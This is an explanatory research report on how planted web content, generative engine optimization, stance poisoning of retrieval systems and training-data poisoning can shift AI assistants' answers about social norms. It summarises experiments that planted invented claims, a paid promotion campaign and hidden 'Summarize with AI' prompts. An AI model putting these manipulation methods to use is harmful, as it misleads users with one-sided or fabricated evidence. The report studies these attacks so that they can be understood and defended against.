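# Manipulating AI assistants' answers about social norms by planting web content

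## How does an assistant look up what is accepted today?

AI assistants are chatbots and AI search tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, that answer questions in their own words. Besides facts and products, people ask them about social norms, meaning what other people accept, expect or treat as proper. For example, they ask how much to tip or whether a job applicant may let an AI write the cover letter. An assistant often searches the web before answering such questions, because its language model was trained on text that ends at some past date. Anyone who can publish a page therefore has some chance of changing the answer. Planted content is material that someone publishes mainly so that assistants will retrieve it and repeat its message. It is part of a wider practice called generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing and placing content so that assistants cite or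 repeat it.

In a hypothetical case, an office worker asks an assistant whether it is acceptable to use an AI notetaker, a program that joins a video call and records and summarises it, without asking the other people in the meeting. The companies that sell notetakers would want the answer to be yes, because every request for permission gives someone the chance to refuse.

### Three claims inside one answer

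The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. Social pressure keeps these rules in place, whether or not they are written down. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of norms among AI agents, adds that members must also have expectations about what others typically do and what one ought to do. A norm therefore consists partly of people's beliefs about each other, and a web page about "what everyone does now" makes a claim about those beliefs.

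Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separated descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what most people approve or disapprove of). In one experiment, they either littered or cleaned a hospital's parking garage, then watched what returning visitors did with a handbill left under the windshield wiper. In the littered garage, 41% dropped it on the floor, compared with 11% in the clean one. The two conditions differed only in the evidence of other people's behaviour, since society's disapproval of littering was the same in both. The psychologists warn that the two kinds of norm are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of.

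Whether a practice is right is a separate question from whether it is accepted. Prevailing norms can be more or less fair, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and people can criticise them.

It could be true that most people at software firms run a notetaker without asking, that most of their colleagues dislike it, and that doing it is wrong (or illegal, where the law requires everyone's consent to a recording). Usage figures are evidence for the first claim and surveys for the second, but the third needs an argument. An assistant that replies "yes, this is now standard practice" has addressed only the first, and leaves the user to infer whether colleagues mind and whether the practice is wrong. A notetaker seller with accurate usage figures can therefore push the assistant toward a more permissive answer without publishing anything false.

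### Why the model's picture goes out of date

A model trained on a fixed snapshot of text can keep reproducing social attitudes after they become obsolete, which *The Gold in Bias* (2026) calls temporal bias. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the example of remote work, which many people once thought unprofessional and many industries now accept. A model trained mainly on text from before the COVID pandemic could repeat the old view. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) argue that norms change too fast and differ too much between communities for knowledge from training to keep up.

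The date at which a model's knowledge stops is uncertain. Developers usually announce a training cutoff, but *Dated Data* (2024) found that the effective cutoff, the date up to which a model knows a particular source, can be far from the announced one, partly because the contents of a web crawl do not match the date of the crawl. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ended in September 2023, although its declared cutoff was July 2024. When asked about later events, the model declined to answer only 32% of the time, so its users would have had little warning. These tests rely on dated facts, but a change in manners has no date to test against, so the lag is probably harder to notice.

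Telling a model the current year only partly helps. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found two separate representations of the present in models. A prompt easily changes the year a model outputs. The other representation, which links years to verb tenses, comes from the original training and resists prompting and further training.

Developers also train models on people's choices between answers, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) objects that these datasets stay fixed while people's moral preferences change. But *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that models' opinions tend to be closer to recent public opinion than to older opinion, perhaps because the people who supply the feedback are living today. If so, the gap between models' opinions and current opinion should be widest for practices that spread around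 or after the cutoff, which may well include the use of notetakers.

Retraining a model for every such shift would be very expensive. The usual substitute is retrieval, which means fetching documents from the web or a document store for the model to use before it answers. When the model writes its answer from those documents, the design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). According to *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency* (2025), keeping an index of documents current is far cheaper and faster than retraining. Norm updating by retrieval uses the same method to correct an outdated picture of what people accept.

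*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether web search helps a model judge social norms, though across countries rather than across time. The researchers gave Google's Gemini about 2,600 short stories and asked whether a character's action was socially acceptable in the setting described. The model scored better with web search, which gave it more facts about norms. But in a separate test, search made it pick national stereotypes more often, apparently because it took on some of the web's prejudices. Raters from ten national cultures also saw no significant improvement in the stories it wrote about their countries.

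A system that learns norms from the public also needs a way to judge how credible its sources are. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that could not assess its users' credibility and that users easily manipulated into producing inappropriate language. One remedy the paper proposes is to hold back a newly learned norm until it has passed safety checks. Web retrieval tends to remove this delay, since a page can affect answers as soon as it is in the search index.

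### From the question to the cited answer

Two studies from October 2026 show much of the process. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) used the companies' programming interfaces to send 651 questions about home internet service and 55 about business software to small models behind the main assistants. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's website returned for 80 general questions, most of them asked 20 times per model. Neither study was designed to examine questions about norms, so the order of the steps should apply to the notetaker better than the percentages do.

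The assistant first decides whether to search. ChatGPT searches automatically when a question might benefit from information on the web, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search*. A question that seems to be about timeless etiquette may not trigger a search, in which case a page planted for retrieval has no effect.

If the assistant does search, it rewrites the question into several queries. Google calls this query fan-out in the guide for website owners that it announced in May (Google, 2026). In Google's example, a question about a weedy lawn becomes separate searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. Jiang and colleagues never saw the user's exact wording among the queries in 1,600 runs of the model GPT-5.5 Instant. The slower GPT-5.4 Thinking sent about twelve queries per answer, over roughly three rounds of searching. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT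 added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand the user had not mentioned to 28%. ChatGPT may also use the user's location and stored memories, so two people who type the same question can set off different searches.

An assistant might turn the question of whether the notetaker is acceptable into the search "AI notetaker etiquette best practices 2026", and vendors write best-practice guides. A publisher can anticipate the query by covering many likely phrasings, though Google treats separate pages for every phrasing as spam when their main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. Established sellers have a further advantage. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT included a brand in its searches in 67% of cases when the underlying model already associated that brand with the question, and in 11% otherwise.

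Next, a search system finds pages for these queries and ranks them. This step is the publisher's main chance to influence the answer. In the home-internet test, all 22,315 links that ChatGPT cited had first appeared in its own search results. On average, the search returned 26 pages per question, and the answer cited three of them. Among pages of the same website, how often and how high a page appeared in the search explained 32% of the variation in citations, while the page's own features explained 2.8%. The only feature reliably associated with more citations was a close match between the page's title or paragraphs and the questions people ask.

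It is unclear how much ordinary search ranking protects an assistant's answer from planted pages. Google says its AI features are rooted in its core ranking systems, which would mean that a planted page has to get past the same filters as any other. But Chen and Koudas found that 93% of the pages Gemini cited were not in Google's top 50 results for the same queries, even though Gemini searches through Google. They used a small model through an API, and Google's consumer search may behave differently.

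The system then selects a few passages from the ranked pages to pass to the model. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a component that scores candidates for relevance and credibility at this stage. A publisher can try to benefit by posting on a site that the assistant already cites often, and many such sites accept posts from new accounts. ChatGPT cited 44% of the pages that its search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. The selection also varies between runs. Jiang and colleagues found that, with GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the pages retrieved for a question appeared in only one of 20 runs. Two colleagues who ask about notetakers on the same afternoon may therefore get answers based on mostly different pages.

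The model then writes the answer, combining the passages with what it learned in training. Chen and Koudas showed models the same eight sources in different orders, and the model behind ChatGPT cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no order effect. They also found that in 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand the user had not mentioned, none of the pages it cited supported the mention, so retrieval does not fully replace what the model learned in training. At this step, the publisher contributes wording and emphasis, and the model can turn a usage figure into a sentence about what people find acceptable.

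Citations come last, and they are less informative than they appear. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) notes that the pages an assistant displays are an incomplete record of the pages it visited. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), drawing on earlier work on citation quality, notes that a link can sit beside a sentence it does not support. A citation also does not guarantee that the source is reliable. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports an audit of four AI search engines in which about 16% of the cited sources were themselves AI-generated. A citation is still valuable to the publisher because it presents the page to the user as evidence.

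### The notetaker question with two sets of pages

Suppose the model receives five pages about recording meetings. The first reports a survey in which most office workers want to be asked before a recording starts. The second is a lawyer's list of places that require everyone's consent. In the third, an etiquette columnist recommends asking. The fourth is a help page where a notetaker company advises hosts to announce the tool. The fifth is a blog post where a rival company calls silent recording standard and cites the number of meetings its product records. A reasonable answer from these pages is that many people record without asking, most people would rather be asked, and some places require asking.

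If the next search misses the survey, the answer loses its only evidence about approval, and the model has to infer approval from behaviour or from the columnist's opinion. If two more vendor posts also replace the columnist and the lawyer, and a sponsored list of meeting trends replaces the survey, the answer will probably become "yes, this is now normal in most workplaces, though a quick mention is courteous", even though nothing about workplaces has changed. The user cannot see that a survey is missing, and may take five links for broad agreement when four of them lead to companies with the same interest.

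The second set is plausible for a new practice, which may be a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that poor ones dominate the search results. Only people's own answers can show what they approve of, and nobody may have asked them about a recent product yet. Its sellers, however, have had a reason to publish since launch.

### Two neighbouring forms of manipulation

Planted content is ordinary text that anyone can read, and an assistant that finds it in a search sees it as apparent evidence. Training-data poisoning instead targets the text that a future model will learn from. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that automated comments could reach about 0.13% of the documents in a large web-crawl corpus after filtering, and cites earlier work in which 250 documents were enough to implant a hidden trigger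 in a model. An attacker who poisons training data must wait for the next model, and cannot remove the effect by deleting the comments.

Hidden instructions, or indirect prompt injection, are commands in a web page or other outside text that try to make the model do something its user did not ask for. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a related technique reported by Microsoft, in which "Summarize with AI" links carry hidden prompts that steer assistants toward recommending particular companies. A filter can look for such commands, but a vendor's blog post that calls silent recording normal contains none, so the filter sees it as it would any other opinion about meetings.

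## How easily does an ordinary web post reach an assistant's answer?

A blog post that calls silent recording normal can affect an answer only if the assistant's search finds it. In March and April 2026, Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai measured how often this happens with posts from ordinary accounts. They recorded which websites ten assistants cite, tried to publish on those websites, planted invented claims there, and then asked the assistants about them. Four of the assistants (ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and Grok) come from the English-language market, and six (Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek) are Chinese. None of the planted claims concerned a norm, so applying the results to norms takes some inference.

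### Which websites assistants cite, and who can post there

The researchers began with 120 questions, divided equally among products, technical documentation, news, and experience or opinion. One question, about how the idea of a successful life has changed between Baby Boomers and Generation Z, came close to asking about a norm. The researchers asked each assistant every question once, and the answers contained 17,211 citations of pages on 6,356 websites.

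A small number of websites received a large share of these citations. Wenxin, the assistant from the search company Baidu, took 70.8% of its citations from 20 websites. DeepSeek had the lowest share, at 20.5%. The median share for the top 20 websites was 45.2% for opinion questions and 30.7% for news. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a separate audit, found that the 25 most-cited websites supplied about 30% of ChatGPT's citations, 28% of Gemini's, 32% of Perplexity's and 16% of Microsoft Copilot's.

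On average, two assistants shared only six or seven of their top 20 websites. Some of the difference comes from assistants citing websites owned by the same company more often. Baidu's websites received 24.4% of the citations from its assistant, Wenxin, nearly 14 times their share on the other assistants. The pattern was almost as strong for ByteDance's websites in its assistant, Doubao. A post that reaches one assistant may therefore not reach another.

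Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied research agents, which are assistants that run many searches and then write a long report. Across 176 questions, pages written by users made up 17–23% of what three openly available agents retrieved, and the agents retrieved the same few pages repeatedly. One agent fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

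The Fudan team then tested whether newcomers could publish on the websites that assistants cite. On each of 22 publishing platforms, they tried to register three accounts and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Fifteen platforms had low or medium barriers to both registering and posting. On 18, new posts went up within minutes or without visible review. Reddit, the most-cited source for both Google AI and Grok, was harder to use because it requires a record of well-received contributions and its communities delete posts quickly. Yahoo accepted articles only from partner media.

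On average, 8.2 of an assistant's ten most-cited websites let ordinary users publish something. This figure probably overstates the exposure because it counts whole websites rather than individual pages. For example, YouTube counts as open to everyone even when the cited video comes from a national broadcaster.

Other audits found that some assistants hardly cite such websites. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real Google queries through several systems. Social platforms made up 0.1% of citations from a small GPT model with web search, but 8.5% of citations in AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. The question-and-answer site Quora appeared for 21% of queries about religion, probably the study's closest topic to norms.

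Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, asked three models about the positions of American and Japanese political parties. Sites where anyone can publish made up at most 0.1% of GPT-5's citations, compared with 12.9% of Gemini's in the United States and 17.2% in Japan. GPT-5 cited almost no such sites even on questions about the Republican Party, where the party's own pages made up only 10.3% of its citations. This suggests that GPT-5's low rate isn't mainly due to parties having official websites to cite, which norms lack.

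This caution about open platforms would not exclude content from the notetaker companies. Mochizuki and colleagues put company websites in the same middle category as news media because they assume that organisations review what they publish. Claude took 59.3% of its American citations from that category. A vendor's guide to meeting etiquette would probably belong there, even though the vendor has an interest in the answer.

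### How the researchers traced their own text

It is usually impossible to tell which page an assistant's claim came from. Liu and colleagues solved this by marking their posts with made-up names, phrases or figures that appeared nowhere else. If an assistant repeats a precise percentage and credits it to an institute that does not exist, the claim must have come from the planted post.

Before publishing, the researchers asked all ten assistants about each invented topic and required that fewer than 5% give a substantive answer, which with ten assistants means none. For topics that people already discuss, they applied the same test to the markers instead.

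They used two measures:

- The citation rate is the share of all responses that link to at least one of the researchers' posts.
- The marker appearance rate is the share of all responses whose text contains at least one marker, whether or not the response links to a post.

The two can come apart, since an assistant can link to a page without using its content, or use the content without a link.

Neither of them shows whether the answer's conclusion changed, which matters most for a norm question. The rates are best read as measures of whether the planted text arrived. Suppose a planted post says 83% of offices now record silently. An assistant might drop the figure but tell the user that silent recording is widely accepted, and the marker rate would miss the post's success. Or the assistant might quote the figure to dispute it, and the marker rate would count that as an appearance.

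### The main experiment

The researchers published 27 articles, one on each of three topics on each of nine platforms. Seven of the platforms were Chinese, and the other two were YouTube and Medium. Over the next seven days, they asked every assistant five questions per topic. Of the 1,004 responses, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% contained a marker.

The results behind these averages varied widely by topic. The first topic was an invented concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", supposedly a way to prevent bubbles from forming in fuel tanks in near-weightlessness. The second was an opinion question that people do debate, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The article on it cited a nonexistent report for the claim that AI tools already complete 91.3% of the tasks once given to junior developers. The third was an invented ergonomic keyboard, with test results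 from a nonexistent laboratory.

| Topic | Assistants that cited a post | Responses counted | Citation rate after first citation | Marker appearance rate after first citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 205 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion topic | 3 of 10 | 85 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 85 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

These percentages are higher than the overall ones because they count an assistant's responses only from the day it first cited a post on that topic. This was meant to separate how often an assistant uses a post from how long its search takes to find one, but it leaves out every assistant that never cited a post. It can also produce odd results for single assistants, such as Yuanbao's 100% citation rate for the invented concept, which is based on five responses.

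The following rough estimates include the assistants that never cited a post. If the 1,004 responses were spread evenly over the three topics, about 39% of responses about the invented concept cited a post and about 20% repeated a marker. For the opinion topic, the figures were about 5% and 1%. Someone who joins an existing debate with a handful of posts should expect rates closer to those for the opinion topic.

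The opinion topic is the closest of the three to a norm question, because the researchers asked the assistants which view they took, which way experts leaned and what they would recommend. But the topic was a forecast, which events will prove right or wrong, whereas a norm depends on what people think now. Among the English-market assistants, only Perplexity cited the opinion posts, and it never repeated a marker. None of the four cited the invented keyboard. Southern's (2026) trade-press article, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, put the more alarming result in its headline but also reported that posts on the other topics mostly failed to reach the assistants' answers.

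The assistants differed widely even for the invented concept. After first citing a post, Grok cited one in 94% of responses and repeated a marker in 53%. ChatGPT's rates were 35% and 10%. Perplexity cited posts in 37% of responses but never repeated a marker. Grok's high citation rate may partly reflect how many pages it cites, about 52 per question compared with ChatGPT's 13, which makes it more likely to include an obscure one.

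A citation is weak evidence that a post shaped the answer, at least when the post comes from an open platform. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the political audit, found that assistants often cited open-platform sources but reflected them poorly in the text. Huang and colleagues likewise found that the summaries underused the forums and social media posts they cited, by up to 22 percentage points.

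### Why the invented concept did so much better

Competition from other pages is the obvious explanation, since many people have written about AI and programmers' jobs, while only the researchers had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol. But Liu and colleagues point out that the topics also differed in novelty and in the kind of question asked, so their experiment cannot isolate the cause.

What the model learned in training probably matters too. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to rank items using text retrieved from the web, then swapped the names of two items throughout that text and asked again. The more the model relied on the text rather than its training, the more its ranking should change. Items moved an average of 2.6 places when they were well known, such as family cars, and 4.6 places when they were niche, such as family lawyers in Toronto.

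A planted page seems to have an advantage on an obscure topic because it has few rival pages and the model's training covered little about the subject. Chen and colleagues found that in rankings of well-known things, about 16% of the items appeared nowhere in the retrieved text. On familiar subjects, the model answers partly from memory, which a planted page cannot change.

### Ten more invented topics

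The Fudan team repeated the test with ten new invented topics, including a snack shop, a television show, a theme park and a photography project. They published one post about each on the three platforms that had worked best in the main experiment, then asked three questions per topic every day for a week. Nine of the ten topics reached at least one assistant. Of the 2,100 responses, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. The equivalent rates in the main experiment, also measured across all responses, were 17.5% and 7.5%.

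The assistants cited the photography project in 58% of responses but never cited a scented storage box, apparently because they mistook its name for something else. DeepSeek cited none of the ten.

The replication makes it much harder to dismiss the Cactus result as a fluke. It provides little evidence about contested questions, because all ten topics were invented and had no existing coverage. The evidence on contested questions still comes from one debate and 85 responses to the same five prompts, repeated daily. Liu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 9.9% for the marker rate on that topic. The real uncertainty is larger, because they calculated the interval as if responses to the repeated prompts were independent.

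### Does the choice of website matter more than the number of posts?

To compare websites, the researchers wrote five pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations. The two articles in a pair had the same structure and length but different markers. One went on a platform that assistants cite often, and the other on one they rarely or never cite. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform appeared in an answer first. The best result for a rarely cited platform came only after 20 posts. On a self-hosted WordPress site, 40 posts produced no citation within a week.

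By contrast, Google and ChatGPT were repeating a false claim within 24 hours of its publication on a personal website with little traffic. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes publishing the claim in one invented article, which ranked Germain first among technology journalists who compete at eating hot dogs.

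The two results may be compatible. The travel destinations were real places that other people had written about, whereas nobody had written about hot-dog-eating technology journalists. An older site with a known author may also do better than a new one.

A later attempt to claim the same title supports the first explanation. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article claiming it, but the assistant kept naming Germain. Germain guesses that a BBC article and several blog posts were by then supporting his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. Notopoulos's invented claim therefore had to compete with his.

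Publishing more posts on a single website increased citations, but with diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues invented six pieces of futuristic equipment and published between one and 20 articles about each on Sohu, a Chinese web portal. Across the ten assistants, the item with one article received 24 citations, the item with two received 61, and the item with 20 received 128, about five times as many as the item with one. Some of the difference may come from the items themselves, since each had a different number of articles. ChatGPT cited none of the articles.

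This suggests that a notetaker company could gain more from one article on a website that assistants already cite than from dozens on a new blog. Crude mass posting may therefore be less of a concern than companies that can place an article in an established publication.

### How quickly posts appear and disappear

Doubao cited the invented concept the day after publication, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. Assistants may pick up such posts quickly partly because they tend to cite recent pages. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the pages that three assistants cited on consumer electronics had median ages of 62 to 90 days, compared with 130 days for Google's results. For cars, the medians were 148 to 217 days for the assistants and 493 days for Google.

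After the measurements on day 11, the Fudan team deleted all 27 articles and kept questioning the assistants for four more days. Citations fell but did not stop, and Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the invented concept at the end. Most citations of the keyboard articles came from Qwen before the deletion and from Yuanbao and Doubao afterwards. Citations of the opinion articles, already rare, had stopped by day 12. The deleted articles probably remained available because the assistants' search systems store copies of pages.

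Assistants may keep repeating a misleading claim about what offices accept even after the company that made it withdraws it. A user who follows the assistant's link might then find nothing there and have no way to judge the source.

Assistant providers can also intervene. Gizmodo found that Google and ChatGPT had stopped naming Germain as a champion after the story became public. In June, after the Fudan tests, Google began a spam update under rules that now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. The exact rates from the spring may be out of date, especially for Google's assistant.

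### What 14 dollars bought

Vendors of GEO services openly sell this kind of publication. Liu and colleagues paid one of them $14 to promote an invented medical-imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the researchers' markers.

The vendor used accounts that had already posted about unrelated kinds of business, which may make its posts harder for a platform to tell apart from ordinary activity. The researchers' tests used accounts without this kind of history, so the results may understate what a professional can do.

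This was a single purchase, and it was confirmed to work on only one assistant. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, got a similar result in March 2026, according to the China Media Project (2026). CCTV asked an industry insider to promote a smartwatch that did not exist, using GEO software bought on an ordinary e-commerce site. A popular chatbot was recommending the watch within hours, and several were doing so three days later. Both purchases promoted made-up things that had no competition, so they show that the service is cheap and fast in the easiest case, but not what it would cost to change an answer about something people already discuss.

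### What this suggests for norms

If competition and prior knowledge explain the results, results for an established norm should resemble those for the opinion topic, while results for a new or niche norm should be closer to those for the invented concept. This is an inference from a few topics, and none of the claims planted in the Fudan study were about what people accept.

For example, etiquette guides, newspaper columns and surveys have covered tipping in American restaurants for decades, and the model's training data includes many of them. A newcomer's post saying that nobody tips any more would have to displace some of those pages in the search results, and then outweigh what the model learned in training. Its odds would probably be similar to those of the article on junior programmers, which assistants cited in about one response in 20.

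A newer and narrower question is whether a therapist may use an AI notetaker without asking the patient. Fewer people have written about it, and the model's training data may contain little on it, so a few posts could make up much of the search results.

Even so, the rates for the Cactus Gravity Protocol are probably higher than they would be for a new norm. The researchers' questions contained a name that only their own posts used, so a search for it returned little else. A question about therapists and notetakers uses ordinary words, so a search will also return general pages on confidentiality, consent and recording. The closest match to the invented concept would be a practice with a newly coined name, described mostly on pages written by the people who coined it.

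A real campaign would also have advantages over the experiment. The Fudan team avoided health, finance and politics, used a few posts per topic, and measured the results over days. A notetaker company can publish for years on a website that assistants may already treat as a source on meetings. It can also cite accurate usage figures, whereas the programmer article depended on a false statistic that an assistant could in principle have failed to confirm elsewhere.

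## How far do one-sided documents move answers to contested questions?

A retrieved post matters only if it changes the model's conclusion. The Fudan team counted citations and markers, which are weak evidence of such a change. The direct evidence comes from laboratory tests, in which researchers build their own retrieval system, choose every document in it, and compare a model's answers with and without the planted ones. In these tests, a handful of planted documents per topic shifted the answers, even when the documents contained nothing false. It is much less certain how much of this shift would appear in a commercial assistant.

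### From false facts to one-sided arguments

In early studies, researchers planted falsehoods. In the best-known attack, PoisonedRAG, they added five false texts per question to a collection of millions of documents. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this could produce the attacker's chosen answer in 90% to 97% of cases. Because each question has a correct answer, such tests are easy to score, and a defender can compare suspicious claims with a trusted reference.

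Contested questions have no agreed answer to check an assistant's response against. Suppose a notetaker company publishes five articles on the benefits of recording meetings, such as better minutes and fewer disputes about who promised what. Every sentence could pass a fact-check, but none of the articles mentions that colleagues might object. An assistant that draws on little else may then answer that recording people without telling them is fine.

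Yang and colleagues describe an attack they call stance poisoning. The attacker plants factually correct but one-sided documents, which changes the mix of evidence the model receives. A text's stance on a question can be supportive, opposed or neutral.

### Two to seven planted documents per topic

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues reported a test of stance poisoning on 210 questions about 42 controversial topics. The topics came from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on both sides of public issues. Topics included standardised testing in schools and the sale of birth control without a prescription.

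The researchers started with a clean collection of 51,898 documents, including 1,478 short arguments from ProCon, split almost equally between the two sides, and 420 neutral passages from Wikipedia. They made poisoned versions by adding two, four, five or seven documents per topic, all supporting the proposition in one set and all opposing it in the other. A language model wrote the added documents from ProCon's sourced material, and their median length was 66 words, the same as for the existing arguments. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents. After settling their disagreements, they judged that the sources supported every checkable claim in those documents and that each took the intended side.

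For each question, the system retrieved the five documents closest to it in meaning and gave them to Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic. Another model, GPT-5 mini, labelled each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The stance score is the average of these labels, counted as +1, 0 and −1:

stance score = (supporting answers − opposing answers) ÷ all labelled answers

If 100 answers support the proposition, 60 oppose it and 40 are neutral, the score is (100 − 60) ÷ 200, or +0.2. Yang and colleagues left out refusals and blocked answers because counting them as zero would have made the model look more neutral than it was.

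The poisoning share is the fraction of a topic's arguments that the researchers planted. With *n* planted documents and *N* existing ones, it is:

poisoning share = *n* ÷ (*N* + *n*)

If a topic has 30 existing arguments, adding seven planted documents makes the planted share 7 ÷ 37, or 18.9%. This is also the average share across the 42 topics at the highest level tested. This calculation excludes the neutral Wikipedia passages and the tens of thousands of documents on other subjects.

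| Planted documents per topic | Average poisoning share | Stance score, supporting documents planted | Stance score, opposing documents planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The scores moved further from zero with every increase in the share. Yang and colleagues note that all eight 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, but the model's score on the clean collection, +0.043, is a fairer baseline. From that baseline, the largest shifts were +0.330 and −0.368, so the opposing documents had slightly more effect than the supporting ones. The weakest result, from two supporting documents per topic, also looks less certain because its interval, +0.014 to +0.215, includes the clean score. The other seven intervals exclude it.

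The clean collection produced nine more supporting answers than opposing ones. With seven supporting documents per topic, the difference was 78 among 209 labelled answers. This increase could come from about 69 answers moving one step, for example from neutral to supporting, or from about half as many switching sides. The stance score cannot distinguish these cases, but the difference matters to users because a neutral answer that starts to lean is harder to notice than one that reverses.

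The labels add some uncertainty. GPT-5 mini agreed with reference labels on 45 of 50 sampled answers, but all 50 came from tests without planted documents.

### Why a fifth of the documents had so much influence

The planted documents made up a larger share of what the model read than of the collection. At the highest level of planting, they were 18.9% of the arguments on the topic, but on average they made up 1.74 of the five retrieved documents (35%) when they were supporting and 1.42 (28%) when they were opposing.

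One possible reason is that the retrieval system favoured their style. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) cites earlier findings that such systems tend to favour text written by language models. If so, a company that publishes model-written guides may gain an advantage in retrieval without trying to.

The shift depends on the other documents the model reads as well as on the number of planted ones. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing five documents from a collection that included planted opposing documents. A method that avoided repetitive documents let through 0.90 planted documents per question, and the answers scored −0.148. A method that reserved places for both sides let through slightly more, 0.99, but the answers scored +0.038. A model that reads one vendor's article may therefore give a balanced answer if it also reads a survey of office workers, but a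 slanted one if its other documents are all product pages.

### Did other models resist?

Yang and colleagues repeated the test at the highest share with four models from other companies. They did not report clean scores for these models, so a high positive score could partly reflect a model's own opinions. The gap between a model's two scores avoids this problem because the model's usual lean affects both equally.

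| Model | Supporting documents planted | Opposing documents planted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.794 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.788 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.809 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.413 |

Four of the five models have similar gaps, which suggests that the effect is not specific to one company's training. Google's Gemma moved about half as far as the three most affected models. It also had the most refused and blocked answers, up to 18 of 210 in one condition, so its scores cover fewer questions. Its answers may lean towards support even without the documents, which would explain why its two scores are so uneven but not why the gap is smaller. Gemma seems to have followed the documents less closely, and the experiment does not show why.

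### Measuring the shift without a neutral point

A score of zero is a sensible target for a set of policy debates in which both sides have serious arguments, but a poor one for a norm question. If most office workers object to silent recording, an accurate assistant should report this, and an evenly balanced answer would mislead the user.

Wu and Saxena, of the National University of Singapore, measure how far the planted documents move an answer from what it would otherwise have been, so they don't have to define neutrality. They call this movement epistemic bias. Their measure relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

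For each question, Wu and Saxena start with a few passages that express different views. They convert each passage into an embedding and find the direction along which the embeddings differ most, using a statistical method called principal component analysis. Since the passages all concern the same question, this direction should run from one side of the debate to the other. The polarization score, PS, is a text's position along it:

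PS(*d*) = *u* · *E*(*d*)

Here *E*(*d*) is the embedding of text *d*, and *u* is the direction, scaled to a length of one. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If *u* is (0.8, 0.6), a passage at (0.5, 0.4) scores 0.40 + 0.24 = 0.64, and a passage at (−0.5, 0.1) scores −0.40 + 0.06 = −0.34, so the two are on opposite sides. Which side is positive is arbitrary.

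The epistemic bias of an answer is then a subtraction:

bias = PS(answer with planted documents) − PS(answer without them)

To test the polarization score, Wu and Saxena asked GPT-5.2 to rate 350 passages on 50 questions, using a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The average rank correlation between the ratings and the scores was 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is strong agreement, but each question had only about seven passages, and both measures are automated. The case for trusting the ratings depends on earlier work that compared similar ratings with human judgements.

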